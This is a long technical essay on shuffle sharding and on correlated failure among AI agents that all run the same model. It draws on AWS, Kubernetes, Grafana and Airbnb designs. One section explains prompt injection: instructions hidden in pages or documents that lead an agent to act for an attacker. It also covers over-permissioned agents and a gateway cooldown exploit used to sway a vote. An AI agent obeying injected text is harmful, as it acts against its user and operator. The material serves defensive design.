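# Shuffle sharding and correlated failure when every AI agent instance runs the same model

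## Tenants, workers and poison requests in a service that runs AI agents

Shuffle sharding divides a shared computer service among its customers so that a problem with one customer rarely takes the service away from another. Each customer gets a small random set of servers from a shared pool, and two customers seldom get exactly the same set. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, devised the method for Route 53, which answers address look-ups for other companies' internet domains. Attackers often flood such services with fake traffic. According to AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, buying more servers could not keep up with attackers, because each server costs thousands of dollars while an attacker can add fake clients for pennies, and enough filtering appliances to cover every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars. AWS has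 since built shuffle sharding into many of its other systems, and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also uses it.

Cloud companies now also rent out AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read material, choose a next step and carry it out with software tools. Many customers share these services too, and their agents often run copies of the same model. An input that misleads one copy may well mislead the others, even if they run on different servers.

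### How one request takes down a whole fleet

A tenant is a customer of a shared service, though the term can also mean a single user or one of several workloads that a company runs. A worker is one unit of the capacity that tenants share, such as a server, a queue, a database or a process that runs agents. AWS's example has eight workers, and without sharding each must be able to handle any request. This keeps costs down because if one worker fails, the other seven absorb its load, so the operator can run all eight at up to seven-eighths of capacity and still handle the loss of one.

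This arrangement fails when a request triggers a bug that crashes whichever worker handles it. AWS engineers call this a poison request, and Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, calls it a "Query of Death". When the first worker crashes, the tenant's software gets no answer and tries again, as well-written software should. The second attempt crashes the second worker, which has the same bug. If the attempts come faster than the workers restart, eight of them are enough to stop the service for every tenant, even if nobody meant any harm. AWS gives the scope of impact as "everything and everyone". Eight requests are far below any sensible limit, and AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* notes that throttling, the usual answer to a tenant who sends too much, does not help here.

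The failure can also spread through overload. In an example from Google, a backend can answer 10,000 requests a second and a front end sends it 10,100. The 100 that fail are retried a second later on top of the normal traffic, so 200 fail, then 300, until the backend crashes and its traffic moves to its neighbours, which then become overloaded too. A fleet that ran normally at 10,000 requests a second may need traffic to fall to about 1,000 before it stabilises if only a tenth of its servers are healthy, because each server that restarts immediately receives the full stream of requests.

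In some designs, a poison request can take down many machines without being retried. Google's search system sends each query to thousands of index machines in parallel. High Scalability's *Strategy* relays a warning from Google's Jeff Dean that a single bad query can therefore bring down the entire cluster, which then takes quite a while to recover. As its own clusters grew to hundreds of machines, Grafana Labs similarly worried that one tenant's poison request could take out a cluster for all the tenants on it.

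### Four fixed pairs

The obvious remedy is to limit which workers each tenant can use. The operator can split the eight workers into four pairs, called shards, and assign each tenant to one shard, for instance by customer number. A poison request then crashes the two workers in its tenant's shard but cannot reach the other six. If the operator has spread tenants evenly, a quarter of them lose service and the rest are unaffected. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* likens this to the bulkheads of a ship, which confine water to one compartment. Engineers call the share of tenants or assets that a single failure can harm its blast radius, and sharding reduces it here from 100 percent to 25 percent.

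Sharding workers into fixed pairs has two drawbacks. If one worker breaks down, the other must carry both loads, so neither can normally run above half its capacity. The benefit also grows only in proportion to the number of shards. With a hundred shards, one bad tenant still takes down one percent of the tenants, nearly all of them only because they share its shard. Shuffle sharding addresses this second problem by assigning each tenant its own random combination of workers instead of a fixed pair.

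All eight workers in this example run the same software, and the request that crashes two of them would crash the other six too. Those six stay up because the request never reaches them. Identical workers with the same flaw are therefore not a new problem for sharding, which depends on the operator controlling which worker receives which request.

### What an agent service consists of

An agent service depends on a model server, which holds the model's weights, the learned numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds to its input. Training sets the weights, the service normally does not change them afterward, and every copy of the model has the same ones. In April 2024, when users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment reposted by Simon Willison, that tens of thousands of identical servers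 were all loading one unchanging file. The hardware has since become more varied. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described serving Claude on three kinds of chip, but under strict standards of equivalence. Operators work hard to make their copies behave alike because customers do not want the quality of an answer to depend on which machine produces it.

On top of the model server run the agent instances. An agent instance is one running copy of the model with its own prompt, memory, tools and permissions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the loop that such an instance goes through:

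1. The instance receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user.
2. In some designs it fetches relevant documents from a database.
3. The model may then reason in writing about what to do.
4. It produces a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, such as a search or a change to a file.
5. Ordinary software executes the call.
6. The result goes into the instance's working text (its context), and the loop starts again from the second step.

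Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* shows how an operator builds this. A program called the harness runs the loop and calls the model. A sandbox, which is a sealed-off computing environment, runs the code the model writes. A session log outside both records every event. Anthropic at first put all three in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. After Anthropic separated them, the harness saw only a failed tool call when a sandbox failed, and it could start a new sandbox. If the harness itself crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Agent services therefore already have good protection against crashes.

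AWS's *Agent deployment models* distinguishes siloed agents, which belong to one tenant and run on that tenant's own resources, from pooled agents, which run on infrastructure shared by all tenants. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* (2026) describes a pooled assistant for clinics and hospitals in detail. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine. The assistant searches only the documents of the clinic whose staff member has logged in, and it accesses memory through temporary credentials that work only for that user's records. Small clinics use an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and hospitals use a larger one from OpenAI. Within each of those two groups, the design separates practically everything except the model weights. A full silo would not necessarily separate the weights either, because it isolates computing resources and data, and two tenants with entirely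 separate machines can load the same model file.

AWS's advice on such systems mainly covers two problems. *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* deals with noisy neighbours, tenants whose heavy use slows down everyone else. *Enforcing tenant isolation* defines isolation as ensuring that one tenant cannot access another's resources. A service can fully meet both standards and still have a thousand agents that would all fail on the same paragraph of text.

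### Inputs that break the machine and inputs that misdirect the agent

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the server samples from these at random. jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a link-blog entry, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's observation that ChatGPT gives different answers when asked the same thing several times. Answers from real services vary even when the server always picks the most likely token. Willison (2025) quotes the same company's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Two copies with identical weights therefore assign the same probabilities, or very nearly the same, when given the same input, but any two of their answers may still differ.

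Attackers have two main ways to manipulate a model's responses. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The agent reads the material while working and follows the instructions as though its user had given them. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way a model takes in text. An ordinary program has separate channels for different kinds of input, but an agent has a single context, in which only textual markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls. The model processes all of this as one sequence, so text from an untrusted source can pass for text from a trusted one. Wang and colleagues also count hostile instructions from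 the user as "direct" injection. Indirect injection, through material the agent reads, is harder for a shared service to handle because the attacker need not be a tenant.

Text, an image or data that makes an agent act against the intent of its user or operator is a poisoned input. The name is close to "poison request" and the two are easy to run together, but they do different things. A poison request crashes or exhausts a worker. A poisoned input leaves the worker in perfect health, and the agent on it goes on reading, calling tools and returning results, now for somebody else's benefit, which among other things makes the failure much harder to notice. There is some overlap, since an input can also send a model into endless reasoning until it has used up the worker's capacity. Researchers have shown less interest in that. Of the 37 papers on attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up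 to October 2025, 30 aimed to change what the system does and only two to make it unavailable. (A count of papers shows what researchers find worth studying, which may not match what attackers actually do.)

### Exposure, susceptibility and authority

How much harm a poisoned input does depends on three things. The first is exposure: whether the input reaches a given agent instance at all. Then comes susceptibility, written θ(x), the probability that an instance fails when it receives input x. It is a probability because of sampling, so an input with θ(x) = 0.3 would succeed in about three runs out of ten. Last is the agent's authority, meaning what its tools and credentials allow it to do once it has gone wrong. For a single instance the three multiply:

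expected harm = (probability that x reaches the instance) × θ(x) × (average damage when it fails, within what its authority allows)

Take some invented numbers. A service runs 1,000 agent instances, a poisoned document reaches 40 of them, and θ(x) is 0.25. On average ten agents go wrong. If the operator finds a way to keep the document from all but four, the average falls to one. The 0.25 has not moved, and neither has the damage that each failed agent can do. (The sum treats all instances as equally susceptible, which is a simplification, since their prompts and tools differ.)

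Authority deserves as much attention as the other two, and operators control it more directly. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* warns that an agent with excessive permissions, once under prompt injection, can touch every resource its role can reach. In Anthropic's first design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Some limits within a system can be weaker than others, as in the clinic assistant. The user's login determines which clinic's records a session may open, but the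 rule that small clinics may look up patients only between 8 in the morning and 6 in the evening depends on an hour that the agent itself supplies. That makes the rule much less reliable if the agent is what has failed.

Poison requests fit the same scheme. In the fleet of eight workers, susceptibility was total because the bug crashed every worker that received the request, so fixed sharding reduced the damage only by reducing exposure. This worked because a request comes from a known tenant and goes where the operator's router sends it. Much of what an agent reads comes instead through its own searches and tool calls, after the router has assigned the request to a worker.

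Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a single adversarial prompt can make all of an organisation's agents fail at once. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) argues that some feature of a shared environment could make many agents fail together, giving one event a far larger blast radius than anyone had planned for. Both describe what could happen, and neither estimates how often copies of a model do fail together. They raise the question of what shuffle sharding achieves by separating the workers of different tenants if every worker has the same weakness.

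## How shuffle sharding makes full overlap rare

Shuffle sharding can use the same eight workers as AWS's fixed pairs and still give each tenant two of them, but the operator draws those two at random. For a fleet of n workers, the method goes like this:

1. The operator picks k of the n workers at random for each tenant. These k workers are the tenant's shuffle shard.
2. The service sends the tenant's requests only to those workers.
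3. If a worker does not answer, the tenant's software tries another one in the same shard, and goes on until it gets an answer or has tried all k.

AWS illustrates this with customers called rainbow, rose and sunflower. Rainbow has workers one and four, and rose has workers one and eight. If rainbow sends a poison request, it crashes worker one, then crashes worker four when rainbow's software retries. The other six workers never receive the request. Rose loses worker one but still gets answers from worker eight. Sunflower also shares a worker with rainbow and keeps running on worker six.

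Rainbow's failure takes down two of the eight workers, a quarter of the fleet's capacity, just as it would with fixed pairs. But with shuffle sharding, fewer other tenants lose all service. Nearly every tenant that shares a worker with rainbow also has one that rainbow does not use, whereas with fixed pairs it would share both. A tenant loses all service only when there is full overlap, meaning that rainbow's failure hits every one of that tenant's workers.

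### How often two shards overlap

To see how rare full overlap is, count the possible shards. An operator dealing out k workers one at a time has n choices, then n − 1, and so on down to n − k + 1. Multiplying these counts every set of k workers several times over, once for each order in which the operator could have dealt it. There are k! such orders (k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1), so the number of different shards is

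C(n,k) = n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) / k!

Eight workers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. If every pair is equally likely, another tenant has a 1 in 28 chance of getting the same pair as rainbow, compared with 1 in 4 when the pairs are fixed.

Partial overlap takes one more step. Suppose all k of rainbow's workers have failed. For another tenant to share exactly j of them, its shard must contain j of the k failed workers and k − j of the n − k healthy ones. There are C(k,j) ways to choose the failed workers and C(n−k,k−j) ways to choose the healthy ones, so

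P(j shared) = C(k,j) × C(n−k,k−j) / C(n,k)

The same formula gives the odds of matching j numbers in a lottery. With eight workers and two per tenant, C(2,0) × C(6,2) = 15 of the 28 possible shards share no worker with rainbow's shard, C(2,1) × C(6,1) = 12 share one, and one shares both workers.

Full overlap quickly becomes rarer as the fleet grows. With 100 workers and five per tenant, there are 75,287,520 possible shards, so about one pair of tenants in 75 million shares all five workers. *AWS Shuffle Sharding* (2019), a blog post about a 2018 AWS talk, gives the full breakdown for that fleet, and the documentation for Grafana's Mimir database gives one for 50 workers with four per tenant. Both breakdowns match the formula.

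| Workers shared with the failed tenant | 8 workers, 2 per tenant | 50 workers, 4 per tenant | 100 workers, 5 per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| 1 | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | – | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 4 | – | 0.0004% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | – | – | 0.0000013% |

In a service with a million tenants and 100 workers, one tenant's failure would cause about 230,000 others to lose at least one of their five workers, but very probably none would lose all five.

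For a fixed shard size, the number of possible shards grows as a power of the number of workers. With four workers per tenant, going from 50 workers to 100 multiplies the number of possible shards by about 17. Adding customers does not change the odds of full overlap for any given pair of tenants, so AWS is a little imprecise when it writes that the numbers get "exponentially better" with more workers and customers.

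Larger shards also produce more combinations, up to half the fleet, but they let one poison request crash more workers. With four workers per tenant out of eight, there are 70 possible shards and the chance of full overlap falls to 1 in 70, but a poison request crashes half the fleet. Only one of the 70 shards loses no workers, and 36 lose two of their four. The method works best when each shard is a small part of a large fleet.

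### Why AWS has published both 28 and 56

Colm MacCárthaigh, an AWS engineer, published two different counts for the eight-worker example. He counted 56 potential two-worker shards in an AWS blog post, and 28 in a later article in the Amazon Builders' Library, AWS's collection of engineering essays. In the blog post, he also put the impact with four workers per shard at 1/1,680 of the customer base.

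The post's figures are too high because they include the same set of workers in different orders. The 56 is 8 × 7, which includes both "worker one, then worker four" and "worker four, then worker one", although these are the same shard. The correct number is 28. The 1,680 is 8 × 7 × 6 × 5, which includes every set of four workers 24 times, so the correct number is 70.

MacCárthaigh caught this slip in the post's opening comparison to hands of cards. In a note at the end, he explains that he first gave the number of possible four-card hands as 7 million, based on permutations, when the right figure was 300,000. He left the worker counts uncorrected, and Bhayani (2026) repeats the figure of 56 in *AWS Route 53 Shuffle Sharding Uses Randomness To Reduce Failure Impact*, a note from August of that year. The error only doubles the apparent protection for shards of two. It matters more for shards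 of four, where an operator who expected to lose 0.06 percent of tenants would lose 1.4 percent.

### What the method gains from retries

All these figures assume that a tenant with one working worker left is fine. That is true only if its software retries.

Suppose that tenants spread their requests evenly over their two workers and never retry. When rainbow's workers crash, tenants with one of the 12 partly overlapping shards lose half their requests, and tenants with the identical shard lose all of them. The average loss is (12 × ½ + 1) / 28, or a quarter. Fixed pairs also lose a quarter of all requests, because a quarter of the tenants lose everything. Without retries, the average loss is k/n under both designs for any fleet, and shuffle sharding only spreads it over more tenants. If a tenant's software retries each failed request once on its other worker, tenants with the 12 partly overlapping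 shards recover and the average loss drops to 1/28.

Other tenants benefit from the combination of random assignment and retries. The number of retries limits the useful size of a shard, since a worker that the software never tries adds no protection. Three retries is a common setting, so AWS suggests four workers per shard. Each retry must go to a different worker, which needs spare capacity to handle it, as in a fixed pair. MacCárthaigh promises "negligible (if any) impact" only where engineers have carefully tested how the software handles partial failure.

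Retries do nothing for rainbow, whose own retry is what crashed worker four.

### Assigning shards by hashing or by search

Infima, a code library that AWS released from its work on Route 53, has two ways of assigning shards. The simpler one is stateless. It converts the tenant's identifier into a shard using a hash function, which turns any name into a number that looks random but is always the same for that name. Every router, and the tenant's own software, can therefore compute the shard without a stored list of assignments.

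The disadvantage is that two tenants can be assigned the same shard. This is unlikely for any given pair, but a large service has many pairs. A thousand tenants make 499,500 pairs, and with 50 workers and four per tenant there are only 230,300 possible shards, so on average about two pairs of tenants will have identical shards.

Infima's alternative is a stateful search that picks a random shard, checks it against every shard already assigned, and picks again if the overlap is too large. In AWS's example, each shard has four of 20 endpoints, and no two shards may have more than two endpoints in common. Random selection without this check would break that limit for about 1.3 percent of pairs.

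In return, the operator has to keep a record of all assignments, and the service has room for fewer tenants. If no two shards may share three endpoints, each trio of endpoints can appear in only one shard. Twenty endpoints contain 1,140 trios and each shard uses up four of them, so the service can hold at most 285 shards, out of the 4,845 possible without the rule. A random search would probably get stuck before reaching that number. An operator with few workers and many tenants may have to settle for hashing.

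*Shuffle sharding and zone awareness* (pracucci, tomwilkie and pstibrany, 2020) describes a fix to the hashing in Cortex, an open-source system for storing monitoring data. Cortex arranges its workers around an imaginary ring, and its earlier code gave each tenant a run of consecutive workers. Tenants who started near each other on the ring therefore shared most of their workers, which shuffle sharding is meant to prevent. The new code uses the tenant's identifier to start a random-number generator, draws one number for each worker the tenant should get, and looks up which worker holds that position on the ring. If the tenant already has that worker, the code moves clockwise to the next worker the tenant does not have.

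Walking on around the ring, instead of drawing another number, keeps shards more stable when the fleet changes. In the proposal's example, a tenant uses workers two and one when a fourth worker joins and takes over both of the tenant's positions on the ring. Walking on gives the tenant workers four and one, while a fresh draw would give it four and three, replacing both of its original workers. When pracucci and colleagues tested a reference version, the overlaps between tenants were very close to the theoretical ones, so hashing seems random enough for the formula to hold.

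A hash value can run short of randomness, though, because it has a fixed number of bits and each worker drawn uses some of them. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs across many machines, has a package called *shufflesharding* that deals a "hand" of workers from a "deck". If the package used every bit, the last worker dealt could come from one half of the deck more often than the other, by as much as three to two. It uses at most 60 bits, which limits the imbalance to 33 to 32.

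### Spreading each shard across zones

Workers also fail for reasons unrelated to any tenant's requests, such as a power cut. AWS divides its regions into availability zones for this reason. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) explains that two zones cannot share a power supply, a core network or even a building. AWS engineers often install new software one zone at a time, so that a bad release does not reach all of them at once.

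A purely random shard can defeat this arrangement. If eight workers stand in two zones of four, then 12 of the 28 possible pairs lie entirely inside one zone, and 43 percent of tenants would have no worker left if their zone lost power. Infima can therefore require each shard to span the zones, for instance by taking two workers from each. (An operator could apply the same rule to model families, on the assumption that two families fail as independently as two power supplies.)

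The rule leaves fewer shards to choose from. With one worker from each zone there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs instead of 28, so the chance of full overlap rises from 3.6 to 6.3 percent. With two workers from each zone there are 36 sets of four instead of 70. The operator accepts somewhat weaker protection against other tenants in exchange for protection against the loss of a zone. In a large fleet, this weakens protection against other tenants very little because full overlap is already so rare.

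### Route 53

Route 53 runs on 2,048 virtual name servers, which AWS can move between physical machines as it manages capacity. Each customer's domain gets four of them, and there are about 730 billion possible sets of four (C(2048,4)). Random assignment would still produce some duplicates among enough domains, so AWS allows no two domains to share more than two servers. If an attack on one domain overwhelms all four of its servers, every other domain still has at least two servers outside that set.

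The figure of 730 billion assumes that any four servers can form a shard, but Route 53 restricts the combinations. AWS's *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation* describes four "stripes" of name servers, one for each of four top-level domains, which include .com, .net and .org. Each customer's domain gets one server from every stripe. If each stripe has 512 servers, there are 512⁴ possible shards, or about 69 billion. The overlap limit reduces this much further. No two domains can share three servers, so each domain needs its own combination of servers in any three stripes. That allows at most 512³ domains, or about 134 million.

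Stripes serve the same purpose in Route 53 as zones do in Infima. AWS typically announces only one stripe from each of its edge locations (the sites around the world that answer look-ups). If a location loses power or receives faulty software, the computer looking up an address can try three other name servers, each in a different place. Some of those servers are further away and slower to answer, which AWS accepts because about 80 percent of computers that look up addresses settle on whichever server responds fastest.

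Route 53 is also an unusually good fit for shuffle sharding because of how its name servers are queried. The computers that look up addresses, run by internet providers and companies around the world, already try another name server when one fails, so AWS did not have to persuade its customers to write retry code.

### Queues at AWS Lambda and a gateway at Airbnb

AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, uses shuffle sharding for queues. Lambda handles more than 15 trillion requests a month, according to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference session. The Lambda team previously used hashing to assign each tenant to a single queue, so a tenant got stuck if it shared that queue with a busy neighbour. *Handling billions of invocations*, by Aleksandrov and Pandey, describes the replacement, in which each tenant has several random queues and the service puts each new message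 in the one with the smallest backlog. With 100 queues and two per tenant, there are 4,950 possible shards, so two tenants have a 0.02 percent chance of sharing the same pair. With three per tenant, there are 161,700 possible shards, and the chance of a full match falls to 0.0006 percent.

Lambda steers tenants' messages away from crowded queues in advance, so tenants do not need to retry to escape them. Both the service and a tenant's software need a visible sign of trouble in a worker, such as an error, a long silence or a growing backlog, before they can switch away from it.

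*SFQ* (Brooker, 2026) combines this shortest-queue rule with an older idea from network engineering, reshuffling the assignments periodically so that nobody stays next to a noisy neighbour for long. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, adds the condition that only a fairly small share of customers are noisy, since several bad tenants together can cover far more of the fleet. Reshuffling also seems better suited to heavy users than to poison requests, because a tenant still sending requests that crash workers would get a new set of workers to crash at each reshuffle.

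Airbnb has a more recent deployment, where the "tenants" are pieces of software within one company. Its Viaduct gateway carries more than 70 percent of the company's API traffic (the requests that programs send one another) and runs code from about 600 internal modules in one shared environment. A single bad query could bring down the whole gateway. Zhang and Sahin (2026), in *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction*, describe how Airbnb divided it into 30 separately scaled deployments. A dispatcher in front hashes the name of each operation, such as fetching a user's profile, and sends it to one of two deployments. (Airbnb calls each deployment a shard, but in the terms used here it is a worker, and an operation's two deployments are its shuffle shard.)

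There are C(30,2) = 435 possible pairs of deployments, so two operations share both deployments about 0.2 percent of the time. They share exactly one about 13 percent of the time and none about 87 percent of the time. The dispatcher adds a step to every request and is one more component for Airbnb to run, but it lets engineers change the routing policy in one place.

Zhang and Sahin report that even with the odds of full overlap at 0.2 percent, Airbnb's engineers still needed hours to find and fix a misbehaving operation, which meanwhile kept disturbing whatever else ran on its two deployments. Airbnb therefore put a layer of rules in front of the shuffle sharding. Engineers can now move a misbehaving operation to its own deployment, or block it if it should not be running. This cut the time to contain a problem from about three hours to about ten minutes.

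### The tenant whose request causes the crash

Shuffle sharding does not help the tenant that sends the poison request, because its own workers crash. That tenant needs other measures, and how well they work depends on the problem. When attackers flood a domain on Route 53, AWS can move the domain to capacity reserved for attacks and filter the traffic there. More capacity does not help against a request that crashes every machine it reaches, so the tenant must stop sending the request, or the operator must block it or fix the bug.

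Replacing crashed workers can make things much worse. Grafana warns about this in Mimir, where workers called queriers run tenants' queries. By default, when a querier crashes, the system immediately replaces it with a healthy one. If the tenant repeats the fatal query, the replacement crashes too and is itself replaced, and this can continue until every querier in the cluster is down. Over a few minutes, the tenant's shard can pass through all n workers, even though it never has more than k at once. Grafana's *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding* contains the same warning for Loki, its system for storing logs.

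Grafana's remedy is to wait before replacing a crashed querier, and it suggests a one-minute delay. During that time the tenant has fewer queriers, and may have none if it keeps sending the query that crashes them, but the crashes are less likely to affect other tenants.

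## What the guarantee assumes about failures

Grafana's crashing queriers show that the odds of full overlap can be correct and the protection can still fail. The overlap formula assumes that a poisonous tenant damages k workers and no more, whereas automatic replacement can hand one tenant the whole cluster, a few workers at a time. The guarantee depends on several assumptions of this kind, which are easier to check as the premises of an argument:

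1. Few tenants are poisonous at the same time.
2. Bad behaviour follows the key by which the service separates tenants, such as a customer number or a user name.
3. Damage travels from one tenant to another only through workers that they share.
4. No code or data common to all the workers fails everywhere at once.

If all four premises hold, a failing tenant takes down only its own shard. Very few other tenants have that same shard, so nearly every other tenant keeps at least one healthy worker. The formula gives only the probability that two random shards are identical. Whether the premises hold depends on the service, and engineers have run into trouble with each of them.

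### Few tenants are poisonous at once

Kubernetes uses shuffle sharding inside its API server, the program that receives every request to inspect or change a cluster. *API Priority and Fairness*, in the Kubernetes documentation, explains that the server sorts requests into flows (one for each user, say) and assigns each flow a set of queues, called a hand. Each new request joins the queue in its flow's hand with the least work, and the server gives each queue roughly the same share of its capacity. The documentation calls a flow that floods the server an elephant and a quiet flow a mouse. A mouse gets good service as long as at least one queue in its hand has no elephant in it. If elephants occupy all of them, the mouse's requests wait behind theirs, and the server rejects any that arrive when the queue is full or that wait too long.

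Kubernetes publishes the chance that this happens for various settings. Three of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Queues per flow | 1 elephant | 4 elephants | 16 elephants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 32 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 8 of 128 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 |
| 6 of 1,024 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

All three settings protect mice almost perfectly against one elephant. But with 12 of 32 queues, four elephants block one mouse in nine, and sixteen block nearly all of them, because each elephant covers more than a third of the queues and sixteen usually leave none free. With 6 of 1,024 queues, sixteen elephants cover at most 96 queues, less than a tenth of the total.

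The same reasoning works for any fleet. Suppose b tenants are poisonous at once, each with k random workers out of n. One poisonous tenant misses a given worker with probability 1 − k/n, and all b of them miss it with probability (1 − k/n)^b. The worker is therefore down with probability 1 − (1 − k/n)^b, and another tenant loses all k of its workers with a probability of about

(1 − (1 − k/n)^b)^k

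This approximation treats the tenant's k workers as if they failed independently. Their failures are not quite independent, because each poisonous tenant hits k different workers. With only one poisonous tenant, the approximation is far too pessimistic (more than 20 times too high with 100 workers and five per tenant), but it is close when there are several.

With 100 workers and five per tenant, ten poisonous tenants cut off about 1 percent of the others, and fifty cut off about 67 percent. In a service with a million tenants, fifty is 0.005 percent of the total.

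The number of tenants matters, although it doesn't change the odds that one given tenant cuts off another. Suppose that one tenant in 100,000 is poisonous at any moment. A service with 100,000 tenants then has one bad tenant, and the chance that it cuts off any other given tenant is 1 in 75 million. If the service grows to five million tenants on the same 100 workers, it has fifty bad tenants, and most tenants are down. The operator therefore has to add workers as the number of tenants grows. With 1,000 workers, the same fifty bad tenants would cut off only about 0.05 percent of tenants.

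Larger shards do not solve the problem either. With 64 queues, going from eight queues per flow to ten makes one elephant 34 times less likely to block a mouse, but it raises the chance that sixteen elephants block the mouse from 36 to 50 percent. The approximate chance of being blocked is lowest when the shard size k is roughly 0.7 × n/b, where n is the number of queues and b the number of elephants. For 64 queues and sixteen elephants, that is about three. An operator would therefore need to guess how many tenants will go bad together before choosing the best shard size. With fifty poisonous tenants on 100 workers, giving each tenant a single worker would cut off about 40 percent of the others, compared with 67 percent at five workers each.

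All of this would matter little if tenants went bad independently, since many of them would rarely do so in the same few minutes. Tenants often share software, though. Kubernetes' *KEP-1040* (2019), the design proposal for the queues, was motivated partly by the risk of a malfunctioning kubelet, the program that manages one machine in the cluster. The proposal aims to confine the harm to that kubelet, and shuffle sharding can do this for one kubelet or a handful. But every machine in the cluster runs a kubelet, often the same version, so a bug that affects one of them at a certain moment may well affect hundreds. Tenants whose agents all run on the same weights could go bad together in much the same way.

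### Bad behaviour follows the key

The operator of any shuffle-sharded service has to decide what counts as one tenant. In Kubernetes, the administrator can separate flows by the user sending the request or by the namespace it concerns, which is a named division of the cluster that often belongs to one team. The design proposal warns that if flows are separated by user but the bad behaviour is specific to a namespace, that behaviour spreads over all the queues.

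A team might run 30 programs in one namespace, each with its own user name, and one faulty setting might make all 30 flood the server. If the administrator has separated flows by namespace, the 30 programs count as one elephant. With 8 of 128 queues per flow, the chance that this elephant blocks a given mouse is less than one in a trillion. If the flows are separated by user name, the same amount of unwanted traffic comes from 30 elephants, which block more than a quarter of all mice.

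An administrator can also choose a key that is too coarse. Kubernetes advises giving each copy of a controller its own user name when many copies are running. Copies that share a name also share a flow, and one broken copy can then starve the rest. The proposal lists four ways clusters identify tenants: by namespace, user name, user name prefix and user group. The released version offers only the first two, so a cluster where each tenant is a group of users has no matching key.

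The proposal leaves a harder case mostly to the administrator. While serving a request, the API server may call an outside program, which then sends its own requests back to the API server. These normally arrive under the outside program's name, so the queues count them together with the rest of that program's traffic, regardless of which tenant triggered them.

Airbnb's gateway assigns shards by operation, regardless of who sent it, which makes sense when a bad query causes the same trouble whoever runs it. A service that rents out agents would naturally assign shards by customer, but agents from any number of customers can read the same poisoned web page.

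### Damage travels only through shared workers

Even a well-chosen key protects only the resources that the shards divide. The queues in Kubernetes protect the API server's processor and memory. The proposal explicitly excludes outgoing network capacity and the performance of etcd, the database that stores the cluster's state. A tenant could keep to its own few queues and still slow everyone down with requests that put a heavy load on the database. Some traffic bypasses the queues, including remote commands and requests from the most privileged group of administrators.

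A service's records can also spread damage. Many organisations put a gateway between their users and the language models they rent or run. The gateway checks each tenant's key and allowance, then forwards the request to one of several copies of a model, called deployments. The LiteLLM gateway records which deployments have recently failed and sends them nothing for a set time, by default five seconds. All tenants share these cooldown records so that when one tenant's request reveals that a deployment has crashed, the others don't waste requests on it.

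*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that one tenant can use the shared records against another. Suppose tenant A uses up a deployment's capacity. The deployment refuses A's next request, and the gateway puts the deployment into cooldown for every tenant. Capacity may be free again a second later, but tenant B cannot use it until the cooldown ends. Gao and colleagues call this leftover exclusion a cooldown landmine.

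In their main test, Gao and colleagues ran four worker processes of the gateway, all sharing a store of cooldown records. They did five pairs of runs, each comparing LiteLLM as released with a modified version that kept a separate record for each tenant when a deployment reported that it was over its limit. In each run, tenant A sent 12 requests, within its allowance of 15 a minute. After both main deployments had recovered, tenant B sent 12 requests. Across the five runs, the released version sent 54 of B's 60 requests to a fallback deployment, while the modified version sent none there.

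Shuffle sharding the gateway's own workers would not have helped B. In the logs, workers excluded deployments because of records that A's requests had created through other workers. Those records were in a shared store, so they would have affected B even if A and B had entirely separate shards.

A displaced request still gets an answer, so 54 out of 60 may be less serious than it sounds, unless the tenant has a reason to use only certain deployments, such as a rule that its data must stay in one region. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues put every permitted deployment into cooldown. The gateway sent B's request to a region that B did not allow in all 20 trials with fallback on, and refused the request in all 20 with fallback off. In another test, where the gateway was not enforcing A's allowance, bursts that took up at most 4 percent of a 90-second period denied B about two-thirds of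 its requests.

The gateway could even count requests it had rejected itself as failures of a deployment. Two requests over A's own limit, neither of which reached a model, were enough to push B onto fallback. Gao and colleagues used this weakness to interfere with a vote. The attacker controlled one of five voters, which always gave the same answer, while the other four asked a model through the gateway. When the attacker cut those four off, all eight decisions that had gone against it changed in its favour. Requiring at least three voters to answer prevented this, but the group then reached no decision on any of the nine questions.

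With separate records, each tenant has to discover an overloaded deployment for itself. When 64 tenants sent requests at the same time, the median number that reached the overloaded deployments rose from 15 to 209. Typical response time with 16 tenants also rose, from about 19 to 25 milliseconds. However, all 40 test requests succeeded immediately after the deployments recovered, compared with none under shared records. Cutting the cooldown from 12 seconds to one was a simpler fix that also let B back in, but it released A just as early and doubled the load on already overloaded deployments.

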